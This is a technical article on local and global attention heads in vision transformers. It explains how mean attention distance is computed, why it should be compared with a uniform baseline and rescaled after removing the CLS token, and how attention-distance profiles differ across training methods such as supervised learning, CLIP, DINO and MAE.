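# Local and global attention heads in vision transformers: what mean attention distance shows and what it does not

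## How a vision transformer moves information between patches

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into small square patches and uses attention to exchange information between them. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. It is based on the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The design changes the original as little as possible and takes image patches as input where a language model takes words. Vision transformers are now the standard backbone for image understanding, with uses from segmentation to the image encoders of vision-language models (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026, *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*).

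Each layer of a vision transformer runs several attention heads in parallel. Some heads draw mostly on nearby patches and others draw on the whole image, and researchers call them local and global heads. The names might correspond to functional parts of the model, or they might only describe where a head's attention weights fall. Deciding between these two readings requires some detail about what a head computes.

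### From image to tokens

The model ViT-B/16 divides a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear projection turns into a vector of 768 numbers called the patch token. (The two figures match by coincidence; the next larger model uses vectors of 1,024 numbers.) Each token keeps its position through all the layers, so every layer has a token for row 3, column 5, though in later layers it may contain information from other parts of the image.

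The model adds a CLS (short for "class") token to the 196 patch tokens. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image and has no position in the patch grid. After the last layer, a small classifier predicts the image's class from this token alone. Some vision transformers average the patch tokens instead, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues found worked about as well once they had adjusted the learning rate.

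Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) stress in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* that shuffling the tokens doesn't change the output each one gets. The model therefore adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector specific to one slot. At the start of training, these vectors contain no information about the grid. In a grid 14 patches wide, for example, the model has to learn from the images that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. By the end of training it has largely learned the layout, since neighbouring patches have similar position embeddings and the pattern of similarities shows the rows and columns.

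In a test on ImageNet with five labelled examples per class, Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured 64.2% accuracy with position embeddings and 61.4% without. Embeddings designed for two dimensions brought no further gain. Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which apply rotations based on a patch's row and column when each layer computes attention, rather than adding anything to the tokens.

### What one head computes

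ViT-B/16 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all. A head multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors per token, each with 64 numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, where $i$ is the token's slot. It then computes

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

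The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a score for how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. The head divides every score by $\sqrt{D_h}$, where $D_h$ is the length of these vectors. Here $D_h$ is 64, so the head divides by 8. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient. The softmax exponentiates the scaled scores and divides by their sum, so the results are positive and add up to 1 for each query. Each result $A_{ij}$ is an attention weight, the share of its attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The output $o_i$ is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by $A_{ij}$.

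For one image, each head produces 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers per token and multiplies it by a further learned matrix. Cordonnier and colleagues write the same operation as a sum with one term per head, where each head has its own block of that last matrix. An experimenter can ablate a head by deleting its term, or replacing the term with its average, and leaving the others in place.

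The layer does not overwrite a token with the result. It adds the result to what was there. With $z$ for the tokens that enter a layer and LN for a normalisation that rescales each token's vector,

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) .$$

The standalone $z$ and $z'$ terms are the skip connections, which carry each token past each operation unchanged. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a two-layer network that is 3,072 units wide in ViT-B/16, processes each token separately with the same weights. Attention is therefore the only step in the layer that moves information between patches.

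Attention weights alone don't show how much a head changes a token, because the head's output is added to $z$. A head may put all its attention on the far side of the image, but if its output is small relative to $z$, the token will change little.

### Fixed neighbourhoods and free attention

Before 2020 convolutional neural networks (CNNs) dominated image recognition, and they handle space in quite another way. A convolution computes its output at position $(i,j)$ as

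$$y_{i,j} = b + \sum_{\delta_1,\,\delta_2} x_{i+\delta_1,\,j+\delta_2}\, W_{\delta_1,\delta_2} ,$$

where $b$ is a constant and the offsets $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ cover a small square, often 3 by 3. The designer chooses the square before training. The weights $W$ depend only on the offset, so they are the same everywhere in the image and for every image. Attention weights depend on the tokens themselves and change with each picture.

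On a 14 by 14 grid, a 3 by 3 convolution moves information by one step, so connecting opposite corners takes 13 layers (real CNNs need fewer because they shrink the grid along the way). Attention connects them in the first layer because it "imposes no locality constraint" (*Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors*, 2025). The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of tokens, which is why the model works on patches. If each of the image's 50,176 pixels were a token, a single head would need about 2.5 billion weights.

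Removing a CNN's locality constraint also removes a useful built-in assumption, that nearby pixels usually belong together. A vision transformer must learn this from data. It could in principle learn to behave exactly like a CNN. Cordonnier and colleagues proved that a layer with $K^2$ heads can reproduce a $K$ by $K$ convolution if each head puts all its weight on a different offset. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) extends the proof to patches, where nine heads are enough if the kernel reaches no further than the adjoining patches, and ViT-B/16 has twelve heads per layer. However, both proofs assume position encodings that express the offset between two tokens, and the original vision transformer does not use encodings of this kind. Cordonnier and colleagues also caution that knowing what a model can do does not reveal how it solves a task.

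Cordonnier and colleagues trained six-layer attention networks on small images and found that the heads in the first layers settled into a grid around the query pixel, while deeper heads attended further away. Their main setup made attention depend only on position, which made a grid easy to find. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence for ordinary vision transformers. It tracked DeiT-S, a plain vision transformer with 22 million parameters, over 300 passes through the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k. The average attention distance fell in every layer during the first few passes. Later, it stayed low in the lower layers and rose again in the upper ones. The architecture did not favour nearby patches, so the lower layers' short range came from training.

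### Model names and training collections

A name such as ViT-B/16 has two parts. The letter gives the size (Base, Large or Huge) and the number gives the side of a patch in pixels, so that a larger number means a coarser grid and fewer tokens. The four models that matter most here have these dimensions for images of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Model | Patch grid | Layers | Heads per layer | Numbers per token | Parameters |
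|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 7 × 7 | 12 | 12 | 768 | about 86 million |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 × 14 | 12 | 12 | 768 | about 86 million |
| ViT-L/16 | 14 × 14 | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | about 307 million |
| ViT-H/14 | 16 × 16 | 32 | 16 | 1,280 | about 632 million |

ViT-H/14 has 512 heads, so a statement about what "the heads" of a vision transformer do may cover several hundred objects.

Researchers trained these models on three collections of labelled images. ImageNet-1k, a subset of ImageNet-21k, has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, according to *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021). JFT-300M is Google's in-house collection. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes it as 300 million images with 375 million labels from 18,291 categories. An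 algorithm assigned those labels from web signals, and roughly a fifth are wrong.

JFT-300M has over 200 times as many images as ImageNet-1k, but it also has 18 times as many categories, noisier labels and often several labels per image. Any comparison between models trained on the two datasets therefore reflects all of these differences, not just the number of images.

Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the training set. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet-1k alone, ViT-L/16 reached 76.5% on ImageNet, below the 77.9% of the smaller ViT-B/16. After training on JFT-300M, the larger model did better, at 87.1% compared with 84.2%. They argued that a CNN's built-in assumptions help when images are few, but that with enough images a model does as well or better by learning the relevant patterns itself.

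### Three claims about local and global heads

Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed a mean attention distance for each head, which is the distance between the query patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention and averaged over queries and images. A head whose tokens attend only to themselves scores 0, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores an intermediate value that depends on the grid, as *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) explains. "Local" then means far below that even-spread value and "global" means near or above it, though nobody has fixed a threshold.

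Plots of mean attention distance have led to three claims, best known from *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021). The first is that the lower layers of a vision transformer contain a mix of local and global heads, and the second is that all heads in the higher layers are global. The third is that large models learn the local heads only with a lot of training data. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 had them after training on JFT-300M but not after training on ImageNet-1k alone, whereas the smaller ViT-B/32 had them in both cases. Because the large models also performed much worse without JFT-300M, Raghu and colleagues suggested that using local information early may be important for strong performance.

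### Two meanings of "local head"

Calling a head local can mean that its attention weights fall mostly on nearby patches, or that it supplies the model with local detail which later layers use. Attention distance measures only the first, but writers easily move between the two. Dosovitskiy and colleagues observed that strongly localised heads are less pronounced in hybrid models, which run a CNN over the image before the transformer, and inferred that such heads may serve a similar function to the early layers of a CNN. The inference is sensible, but the comparison did not test it by removing a head to see what would be lost. The CNN also changes what every token contains, which could shift the attention weights for other reasons.

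A head's attention pattern does not determine its role. Mean attention distance uses only the weights $A_{ij}$, but a head's contribution also depends on the values $v_j$ and on the matrix that maps its output back into the token. Two heads could have identical weights, with one copying the colour of the neighbouring patches and the other adding almost nothing. A head with a large attention distance can also act like one element of a widely spaced convolution, for example by always attending to the patch seven columns to the left, regardless of content.

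The attention weights of a trained model are the right evidence for a claim about spatial pattern, provided they are measured over enough images and their mean distance is compared with the value that evenly spread attention would give on the same grid. It also helps to look at the individual attention maps, since very different maps can have the same mean distance.

Testing a claim about what attention heads do requires an intervention. The experimenter ablates the heads, measures the change in later representations or in the model's answers, and compares it with the effect of ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers. *Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) ranked the heads of video transformers by how much ablating them in random groups reduced accuracy. Ablating heads in groups is useful because other heads can often make up for the loss of one, so a small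 effect from ablating a single head is weak evidence that it has no role.

Even a large effect would show only that the model needs the head, not that it needs the head to be local. Testing the second claim requires disturbing the spatial part of the head while leaving the rest intact. Mannes and colleagues came close to this in models with rotary embeddings. They turned off the rotations in the first six layers, which deprived the tokens of position information, and found that the later layers, with rotations on, rebuilt part of it. They then repeated the test with one head's rotations kept off throughout, leaving its values and its response to image content unchanged. In one model, doing this to head 6 reduced how well a simple classifier could recover a patch's row by 5.2 percentage points, but barely affected recovery of its column. Such a classifier shows only that the tokens contain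 the information, not that the model uses it, so they also measured ImageNet accuracy. It fell most when they turned off the rotations of the head that mattered most for the rebuilding.

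## Computing the mean attention distance of a head

The mean attention distance turns the tens of thousands of weights that a head produces for each image into a single number. For one head and one image, let $A_{ij}$ be the attention weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, let $\mathbf{p}_i$ be the row and column of patch $i$, and let $s$ be the width of a patch in pixels. With $N$ patches, the distance is

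$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde A_{ij}\; s\,\lVert \mathbf{p}_i-\mathbf{p}_j\rVert, \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} A_{im}} .$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The second equation rescales each patch's weights to sum to 1 over the patches alone, because some of the original weight went to the CLS token. The procedure for ViT-B/16 is as follows.

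1. Run the trained model on an image, with any dropout switched off, and save each head's weights after the softmax. This gives a table of 197 by 197 numbers per head.
2. Delete the row and the column of the CLS token, which leaves 196 by 196, and divide each row by its sum.
3. Build a second table of the same size with the distance between every pair of patches. If the count starts at 0, patch $i$ lies in row $\lfloor i/14 \rfloor$ and in the column given by the remainder. This table is the same for every head and every image.
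4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up each row. The result is one average distance for each of the 196 query patches.
5. Average over the queries and then over many images, which leaves one number per head.
6. For a plot, sort the heads of each layer from the shortest distance to the longest.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 128 images in step 5. Later studies mostly use more. Raghu and colleagues used 5,000. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2023), which compares vision transformers trained in six different ways, also used 5,000, taking 100 from each of 50 ImageNet classes. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) used 12,419.

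Using more images makes the average more stable, but the average doesn't show how much a head varies from one image to the next. A head with a mean attention distance of 0 pixels on half the images and 200 on the other half averages 100 pixels, the same as a head with a distance of 100 pixels on every image.

Step 6 affects how a plot looks. Raghu and colleagues sorted the heads within each of the two lowest and two highest layers, so every curve in their plots rises from left to right. The horizontal position is only a rank, so the third point on the curve for layer 1 and the third point on the curve for layer 2 come from unrelated heads, as do points at the same position in plots of two different models. A reader can see from such a curve how low it starts, how high it ends and how many heads lie in between. Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead drew one dot per head above its layer number,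 which shows the same spread without placing the heads in a sequence.

### A grid of four patches

Take an image cut into a 2 by 2 grid and measure in patch widths, so that $s = 1$. From any patch, the distances to the four patches are 0 (itself), 1, 1 and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ (the diagonal neighbour). Suppose that every patch gives 0.7 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to each of the others. Each query then scores

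$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1.41 = 0.34 .$$

All four queries give the same result, so the head's mean attention distance is 0.34 patch widths. A head that attends evenly gives each patch a weight of 0.25, so its mean attention distance is $0.25 \times (0 + 1 + 1 + 1.41) = 0.85$ patch widths.

The first head therefore scores 40% of what even attention would give. Its weights are equivalent to putting 0.6 on the query's own patch and spreading the remaining 0.4 evenly over all four patches, and only the evenly spread part adds distance.

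Even attention doesn't give the highest possible score. If every patch attended only to the patch diagonally opposite, the head would score 1.41.

### The uniform baseline

The uniform baseline is the mean attention distance of a head that attends equally to all patches. It equals the average distance between two randomly chosen patches, which may be the same patch, so it depends only on the grid.

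For a grid with $G$ patches on each side, start with the rows alone. Of the $G^2$ ordered pairs of rows, $G$ pairs are zero steps apart, and $2(G-a)$ pairs are $a$ steps apart for every $a$ from 1 to $G-1$. Write $n_a$ for these counts. The columns have the same counts, which gives

$$U(G) = \frac{1}{G^4}\sum_{a=0}^{G-1}\sum_{b=0}^{G-1} n_a\, n_b \sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

in patch widths. For the 2 by 2 grid both counts are 2, and the sum is $(4 \times 1 + 4 \times 1 + 4 \times 1.41)/16 = 0.85$, as before. As the grid gets finer, $U$ approaches 0.521 times the side of the image, the average distance between two random points in a square.

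The table gives the baseline for each relevant grid in four units that researchers use or could use. The 8 by 8 grid comes from the small models in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, which used images as small as 32 by 32 pixels. The other rows assume images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Grid | Example | Patch widths | Pixels | Fraction of image side | Fraction of grid diagonal |
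|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | ViT-B/32 | 3.61 | 115.5 | 0.516 | 0.425 |
| 8 × 8 | 4-pixel patches | 4.14 | 16.5 | 0.517 | 0.418 |
| 14 × 14 | ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 | 7.28 | 116.5 | 0.520 | 0.396 |
| 16 × 16 | ViT-H/14 | 8.33 | 116.6 | 0.520 | 0.392 |

A plot of attention distances is very hard to interpret without this baseline. In an image 224 pixels wide, a head with a mean distance of 100 pixels is at 86% of the baseline, so it scores only slightly less than a head that ignores position, even though 100 pixels is less than half the image's width. The same is true of distances scaled to between 0 and 1. On an 8 by 8 grid, a head at 0.32 of the diagonal is at about three quarters of the baseline, and its mean distance is well beyond the neighbouring patches.

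A head's mean attention distance can match the baseline even if its attention is uneven. Suppose that every query in a 14 by 14 grid puts all its weight on the same patch. If that patch is one of the four in the middle of the image, the head's mean distance is 86 pixels, and if it is in a corner, 161. Neither head is local, even though each attends to only one patch. Some mixture of the two patterns would have a mean distance of exactly 116.5 pixels. Distinguishing such a head from one with even attention requires another measure, such as attention entropy.

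### Units, patch size and edges

The main studies don't share a unit. Dosovitskiy and colleagues and Raghu and colleagues report pixels. Walmer and colleagues scale the token grid to fit a square with sides of length 1. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues divide by the largest distance on the grid, which runs between the centres of two opposite corner patches, and *Inducing Spatial Locality* does the same. For a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches, that diagonal is $13\sqrt{2} \times 16 \approx 294$ pixels. So the conversions are

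$$D_{\text{pixels}} = 224 \times D_{\text{side}} = 294 \times D_{\text{diagonal}} .$$

A score of 0.3 thus means 67 pixels in one paper and 88 in another. Distances in the unit square also depend on how the patches are placed in it. If the patches fill the square, neighbours are 1/14 apart and the baseline is 0.520. If the centres of the corner patches sit on the corners of the square, neighbours are 1/13 apart and the baseline is 0.560.

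Dividing by the diagonal makes models comparable only when they have the same grid, as they did in *Inducing Spatial Locality*. The baseline in this unit drops from 0.425 for ViT-B/32 to 0.392 for ViT-H/14, although attention is even in both. In pixels, the baseline hardly changes as long as the images are the same size. Image size is easy to overlook, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models at 384 by 384 pixels, but their plot of attention distances gives the image width as 224. At 384 pixels, 16-pixel patches make a 24 by 24 grid with a baseline of about 200 pixels. The safest number to compare is the ratio $D/U$, which has no unit and equals 1 for even attention on any grid.

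This ratio still depends on patch size. With 16-pixel patches, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the 3 by 3 block of patches around the query has a mean distance of about 17 pixels, or 14% of the baseline. With 32-pixel patches, the mean is 32 pixels, or 28%, because neighbouring patches are twice as far apart. The shortest nonzero distance in ViT-B/32 is 32 pixels, and anything that happens within a patch counts as zero. If a plot shows longer distances for the local heads of ViT-B/32 than for those of ViT-L/16, part of the gap may come from patch size.

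A query's average distance also depends on how close it is to the edge of the image. Under even attention on the 14 by 14 grid, the average is 161 pixels for a query in the corner and 86 for one in the middle. For a local head, the distance is instead shorter near the edge. In a corner, the 3 by 3 block loses five of its nine patches, and the score falls from 17 pixels to 14. About a quarter of the patches in a 14 by 14 grid lie on the border, as do nearly half of those in a 7 by 7 grid. The baseline averages over the same queries as the head's own score, so comparing the two corrects for edge effects in global heads. It doesn't correct for them in local heads, but the error there is only a pixel or so.

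### What to do with the CLS token

The CLS token has no position in the image, so its distance to a patch is undefined. Deleting its row, which holds its attention as a query, leaves the other rows unchanged, but deleting its column removes weight from them. If a share $c_i$ of patch $i$'s attention goes to the CLS token, the patch's weights for the 196 patches sum to only $1 - c_i$.

Two treatments are in use. One is to rescale each row so that it again adds up to 1, as in the formula at the start of this section. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues do this, and so does *Inducing Spatial Locality*. The other is to leave the rows as they are, which gives

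$$D_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-c_i)\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the correct average distance for query $i$. If every patch gives 60% of its attention to the CLS token, the head scores 0.4 of its true distance. An evenly spread head on a 14 by 14 grid would then appear at 47 pixels instead of 116.5, and look local.

Leaving out the rescaling has the same effect as placing the CLS token at distance zero from every query. In the 2 by 2 grid, a head that gives 0.6 to the CLS token and 0.1 to each of the four patches gets a raw score of 0.34. The earlier head that gave 0.7 to the query's own patch gets the same score, even though it concentrates its attention there while the first head spreads its patch attention evenly.

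The error can also change how the heads rank. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the CLS token and spreads the rest evenly over the patches gets a raw score of 12 pixels, so it ranks as more local than the head that attends only to the 3 by 3 block around each query (17 pixels).

The share of attention that patches give to the CLS token can vary a good deal between layers. If attention were even, the share would be 1/197, and the resulting error of half a percent would not matter. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues measured the share separately by averaging the original weight that patches give to the CLS token. Some of their models were trained with DINOv3, a method that needs no labels, and gained layers during training. In these models, the share peaked around layer 3. A raw score would have lowered the distance at that layer more than at neighbouring layers, for reasons unrelated to space.

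Many recent models also have register tokens, which are extra tokens without a position and need the same treatment. They can matter a lot. Mannes and colleagues attributed four fifths of the spatial structure in a DINOv3 model's early token vectors to the registers.

Rescaling has a drawback too, because it hides how much attention a head gives to the CLS token. If a head gives 95% of its attention to that token, the rescaled distance describes only the remaining 5%, yet the plot shows the head as a dot like any other. Such a head may be doing very little with the patches, whatever its distance. Reporting the CLS share next to the distance, as Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues do, solves the problem with almost no extra effort.

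### What the published code does

*Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Roy Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), a Keras tutorial that anyone computing the measure today is likely to come across, follows the steps above except that it never rescales the rows. Its function removes the row and column of the CLS token, checks that the number of remaining patches is a perfect square, multiplies the weights by the distances in pixels, sums over the attended patches and averages over the queries. According to a comment in the code, it uses a sum because the weights add up to 1, but this is no longer true once the CLS token is removed. The tutorial's distances are therefore raw scores, too low by the share of attention that went to the CLS token.

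The fix is one line, placed directly after the cut:

`attention_weights = attention_weights / attention_weights.sum(axis=-1, keepdims=True)`

The omission may affect one of the tutorial's findings. From 1,000 ImageNet images, Roy Gosthipaty and Paul concluded that a ViT-B/16 has shorter attention distances when it learns partly by imitating a CNN. The imitating model has a second extra token, used for the imitation, and the function drops both extra tokens. Any attention from the patches to this second token lowers only the imitating model's score. The conclusion may still be right, but these plots can't distinguish shorter distances from more attention to the extra tokens.

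A second mistake, harmless once noticed, is that the plotting code labels the horizontal axis "Attention Head" when its values are layer numbers. The heads of each layer are plotted above one another.

The tutorial took its function from *Mean attention distance* (Raghu, 2022), a short piece of code by the 2021 study's first author. This version has no step for removing the CLS token. It only checks that the number of tokens is a perfect square, and since 197 isn't one, it stops with an error unless the user has already removed the token. The user must also decide whether to rescale. In a comment below the code, a reader pointed out the omission and asked whether it was intentional.

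Neither Dosovitskiy and colleagues nor Raghu and colleagues state in their original papers how they treated the CLS token, and code released in 2022 is weak evidence of what either group ran earlier. So their published distances could be either correct or raw scores.

A raw score can only be too low, however, so the possible error doesn't affect all of the claims equally. If the heads in the higher layers still score near the baseline, their true distances are at least that long, and the claim that these heads are global is safe. The claim that the lower layers contain local heads is less certain, because a head that gives a large share of its attention to the CLS token would look local in a raw plot. The comparison between training sets is also less certain, since a model trained on JFT-300M might give more attention to the CLS token in its lower layers than one trained on ImageNet-1k. Recomputing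 the distances with rescaled rows would remove this source of error.

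## What the published plots show, layer by layer

The claim that attention widens with depth comes from a plot by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, with one dot for each of the 16 heads in every layer. In the low layers, some heads attended to much of the image, while others attended only to small regions at or near the query patch. Attention distances grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely.

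They also wrote that the distance grows with depth "for all heads". This can't be literally true, since each head belongs to one layer and has no counterpart in the next. The plot does support the claim that the shortest distances in each layer get longer with depth. Distances already near the uniform baseline of about 117 pixels have little room to increase, so the layer average probably grows mostly because short-range heads become rarer.

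Raghu and colleagues found the same in models trained on JFT-300M and made the stronger claim that all heads in the higher layers are global. However, they plotted fewer layers, only the two lowest and two highest in each model, which is 4 of 24 in ViT-L/16 and 4 of 32 in ViT-H/14. The plots show how the two ends of the network differ, but between them mean attention distance could rise steadily, or fall and then rise.

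### Hybrids with a convolutional front end

Attention is less local in hybrid models, in which a ResNet (a widely used type of CNN) processes the image first. This led Dosovitskiy and colleagues to compare local heads with a CNN's early layers. If the two do a similar job, a model that has learned local heads should gain little from added convolutions. The accuracy figures partly fit this. After training on JFT-300M, ViT-B/16 reached 84.2% on ImageNet, and the matching hybrid reached 85.6% with about a fifth more computation. For ViT-L/16 on the longer training schedule, accuracy was 87.1% with or without the ResNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found the lack of gain in the larger model somewhat surprising, since one might expect convolutions to help at any size.

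Equal accuracy doesn't show which part of the large model makes the convolutions redundant. It could be the local heads, or the learned filters that project each patch to a token, since these already pick up fine structure within the patch. A hybrid might have fewer local heads simply because its convolutions overlap. Each feature vector already contains information from the neighbouring squares, so attending to those neighbours would add less new information.

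### Distances before and after training

A trend across layers could come from the architecture or from training. In *Multiscale Vision Transformers*, Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) measured attention distance in a ViT-B with random weights and again after training. Their models classified short videos from the Kinetics dataset, so the distances aren't comparable with those of image models, but the difference between the two measurements can still show what training changed.

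In a plain vision transformer, the rise in mean attention distance with depth comes from training. With random weights, every layer had roughly the same mean distance. A likely reason is that small random weights produce scores near zero, so the softmax spreads attention almost evenly. After training, the distance rose consistently with depth, and the heads within a layer were more alike towards the top.

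The multiscale model, MViT, starts with a fine grid of tokens and merges them in stages, in one version from 56 by 56 per frame down to 7 by 7. With random weights, the mean attention distances of its layers already spanned a range about four times as wide as in the plain model. After training, the distances went up and down across the layers, and the heads in the higher layers still differed from one another.

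Fan and colleagues took the plain model's converging heads as a sign that some of its capacity may go to redundant computation. This is weak evidence, because two heads with the same attention distance can attend to different places. The comparison shows that good recognition doesn't require a steady rise in attention distance. MViT-B classified 77.2% of the videos correctly, compared with 68.5% for ViT-B, with fewer than half as many parameters. The designs differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to attention distance.

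### Six training tasks compared

The models so far all learned from class labels. Walmer and colleagues kept the architecture fixed at ViT-B/16 and compared models that had learned from six different tasks:

| Model | Training task | Training images | Heads in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised | Predict the class label | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | All global |
| CLIP | Match images with their captions | 400 million captioned images | All global |
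| DINO | Match the output of a slowly updated copy of the model across views of an image | ImageNet-1k without labels | All global |
| MoCo v3 | Recognise altered views of the same image | ImageNet-1k without labels | All global |
| MAE | Reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches (75% of the image) | ImageNet-1k without labels | Local and global |
| BEiT | Predict a code for each hidden patch (about 40% of the image) | ImageNet-1k without labels | Local and global |

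Most layers in these models contained both local and global heads, so the mixture isn't limited to the lowest layers. The layer averages followed a pattern that the earlier papers had not described. In all six models, the first layers had relatively many global heads, and the average distance then fell to a low around layers 3 to 6. It climbed again in the four models trained with labels, captions or altered views, but stayed lower in MAE and BEiT.

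The difference in the last layers follows the training task more closely than the training data. DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT were all trained on the same images without labels, but of these only DINO and MoCo v3 ended with exclusively global heads. CLIP was trained on a far larger collection and ended like DINO. Other parts of the training recipe also varied, such as how strongly each method altered the images, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the task. The task is still a plausible cause, because a label or caption concerns the whole image, whereas reconstruction requires a separate prediction for each hidden patch.

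Walmer and colleagues then extended the measurement to 20 models in four sizes, from Small to Huge, with patches 8 to 32 pixels wide. Attention distance in the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models again started high, dipped and rose, and the MAE models again had lower distances in their later layers. They concluded that the order of local and global processing depends mainly on the training task and hardly on model size or patch size. However, the collection has only one fully supervised Large model, and its only Huge model is an MAE.

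Heads described as "all global" can also attend in different ways. In the later layers of the supervised model and CLIP, Walmer and colleagues found that many heads concentrate on the same few patches, whose positions change from image to image and have no evident meaning. Such a head can have a long mean distance without gathering information from across the image.

### Why the earlier plots show no dip

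The two sets of plots conflict less than Walmer and colleagues suggested when they contrasted the early global heads and the dip with Raghu and colleagues' findings. The dip is in layers 3 to 6 of a 12-layer model, between a quarter and half of the way up. At the same relative depth, it would fall around layers 6 to 12 of ViT-L/16 and layers 8 to 16 of ViT-H/14, which Raghu and colleagues did not plot. They found a mixture of local and global heads in the lowest layers, which is compatible with a high average there.

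The conflict with Dosovitskiy and colleagues is more direct, because they plotted every layer and reported that attention distance grows with depth. Part of the conflict may come from how they summarized the plot. With 16 dots per layer, a reader can see the overall increase but easily miss a modest dip in the average.

Another study makes this more likely. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) plots individual heads for a ViT-B trained with MoCo v3, the same model size and training method that Walmer and colleagues used. It describes attention as local in the lower layers and more global in the higher ones, and does not mention a dip. The two studies therefore described the same kind of model differently, one from a plot of individual heads and the other from layer averages.

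Model size can't explain the contrast by itself, since the fully supervised ViT-L/16 in the larger comparison had the dip too. The remaining explanation is the training data, since the supervised models of Walmer and colleagues were trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, and those of Raghu and colleagues on JFT-300M. The number of images is probably not the cause, because CLIP had the dip after training on 400 million. Something else about JFT-300M or its training recipe could matter, and plotting the middle layers of the JFT models would settle whether it does.

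Attention to the CLS token could also produce a dip if it peaked around layers 3 to 6 and the rows were not rescaled. Missing middle layers are still the best explanation for the contrast with Raghu and colleagues' results, because that explanation requires neither a measurement error nor a difference between the models.

### Models trained to fill in hidden patches

Another study supports the exception for MAE and BEiT. Xie and colleagues compared a supervised model and MoCo v3 with SimMIM, another method that hides patches and trains the model to predict their pixels. Attention became more global with depth in the supervised model and MoCo v3. SimMIM had both local and global heads in every layer. Its average attention distance was like that of the supervised model's lower layers and fell slightly towards the top.

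Xie and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the reconstruction task by changing the share of the image that they hid and the size of the hidden squares. They summarised both as the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. Models trained with an average of about 10 to 20 pixels had short attention distances and performed best after further training on ImageNet. This result is valuable because the training method stayed the same while the masks changed. However, the models used Swin, which limits attention to windows of the image, so the details may not carry over to plain vision transformers. The result also links short attention distances with good performance without showing that one causes the other.

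During training, MAE's encoder receives only the visible quarter of the patches, 49 out of 196, but researchers measure its attention on complete images. A head that learned to attend to the nearest visible patches will have closer ones available in a complete image, so its attention distance may shrink. BEiT and SimMIM keep a token for every hidden patch, so their encoders always process the full grid. Their late layers also contain local heads, so the missing patches can't be the only reason MAE has them.

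The pattern extends to other models. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (2023) mainly compared MoCo with SimMIM, but it also checked other methods and model sizes and found consistent attention distances within each of the two families. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derived a similar contrast mathematically from how attention changes during training on a simplified model of image data. There, MAE learns diverse attention patterns, while attention collapses to global patterns when the model is trained on altered views.

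But reconstruction doesn't always keep the upper layers local. *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) trained an MAE with a ViT-B/16 encoder on images of faces. When the hidden patches were chosen at random, attention was more local in the lower layers and gradually became global, as in supervised models. Other ways of choosing the hidden patches changed the profile, and one gave a balanced mixture of local and global attention throughout the layers. Faces have a regular layout, so distant patches may be unusually helpful for filling in a gap, as when one eye helps predict the other. The depth profile depends on the images and the masks as well as the training method.

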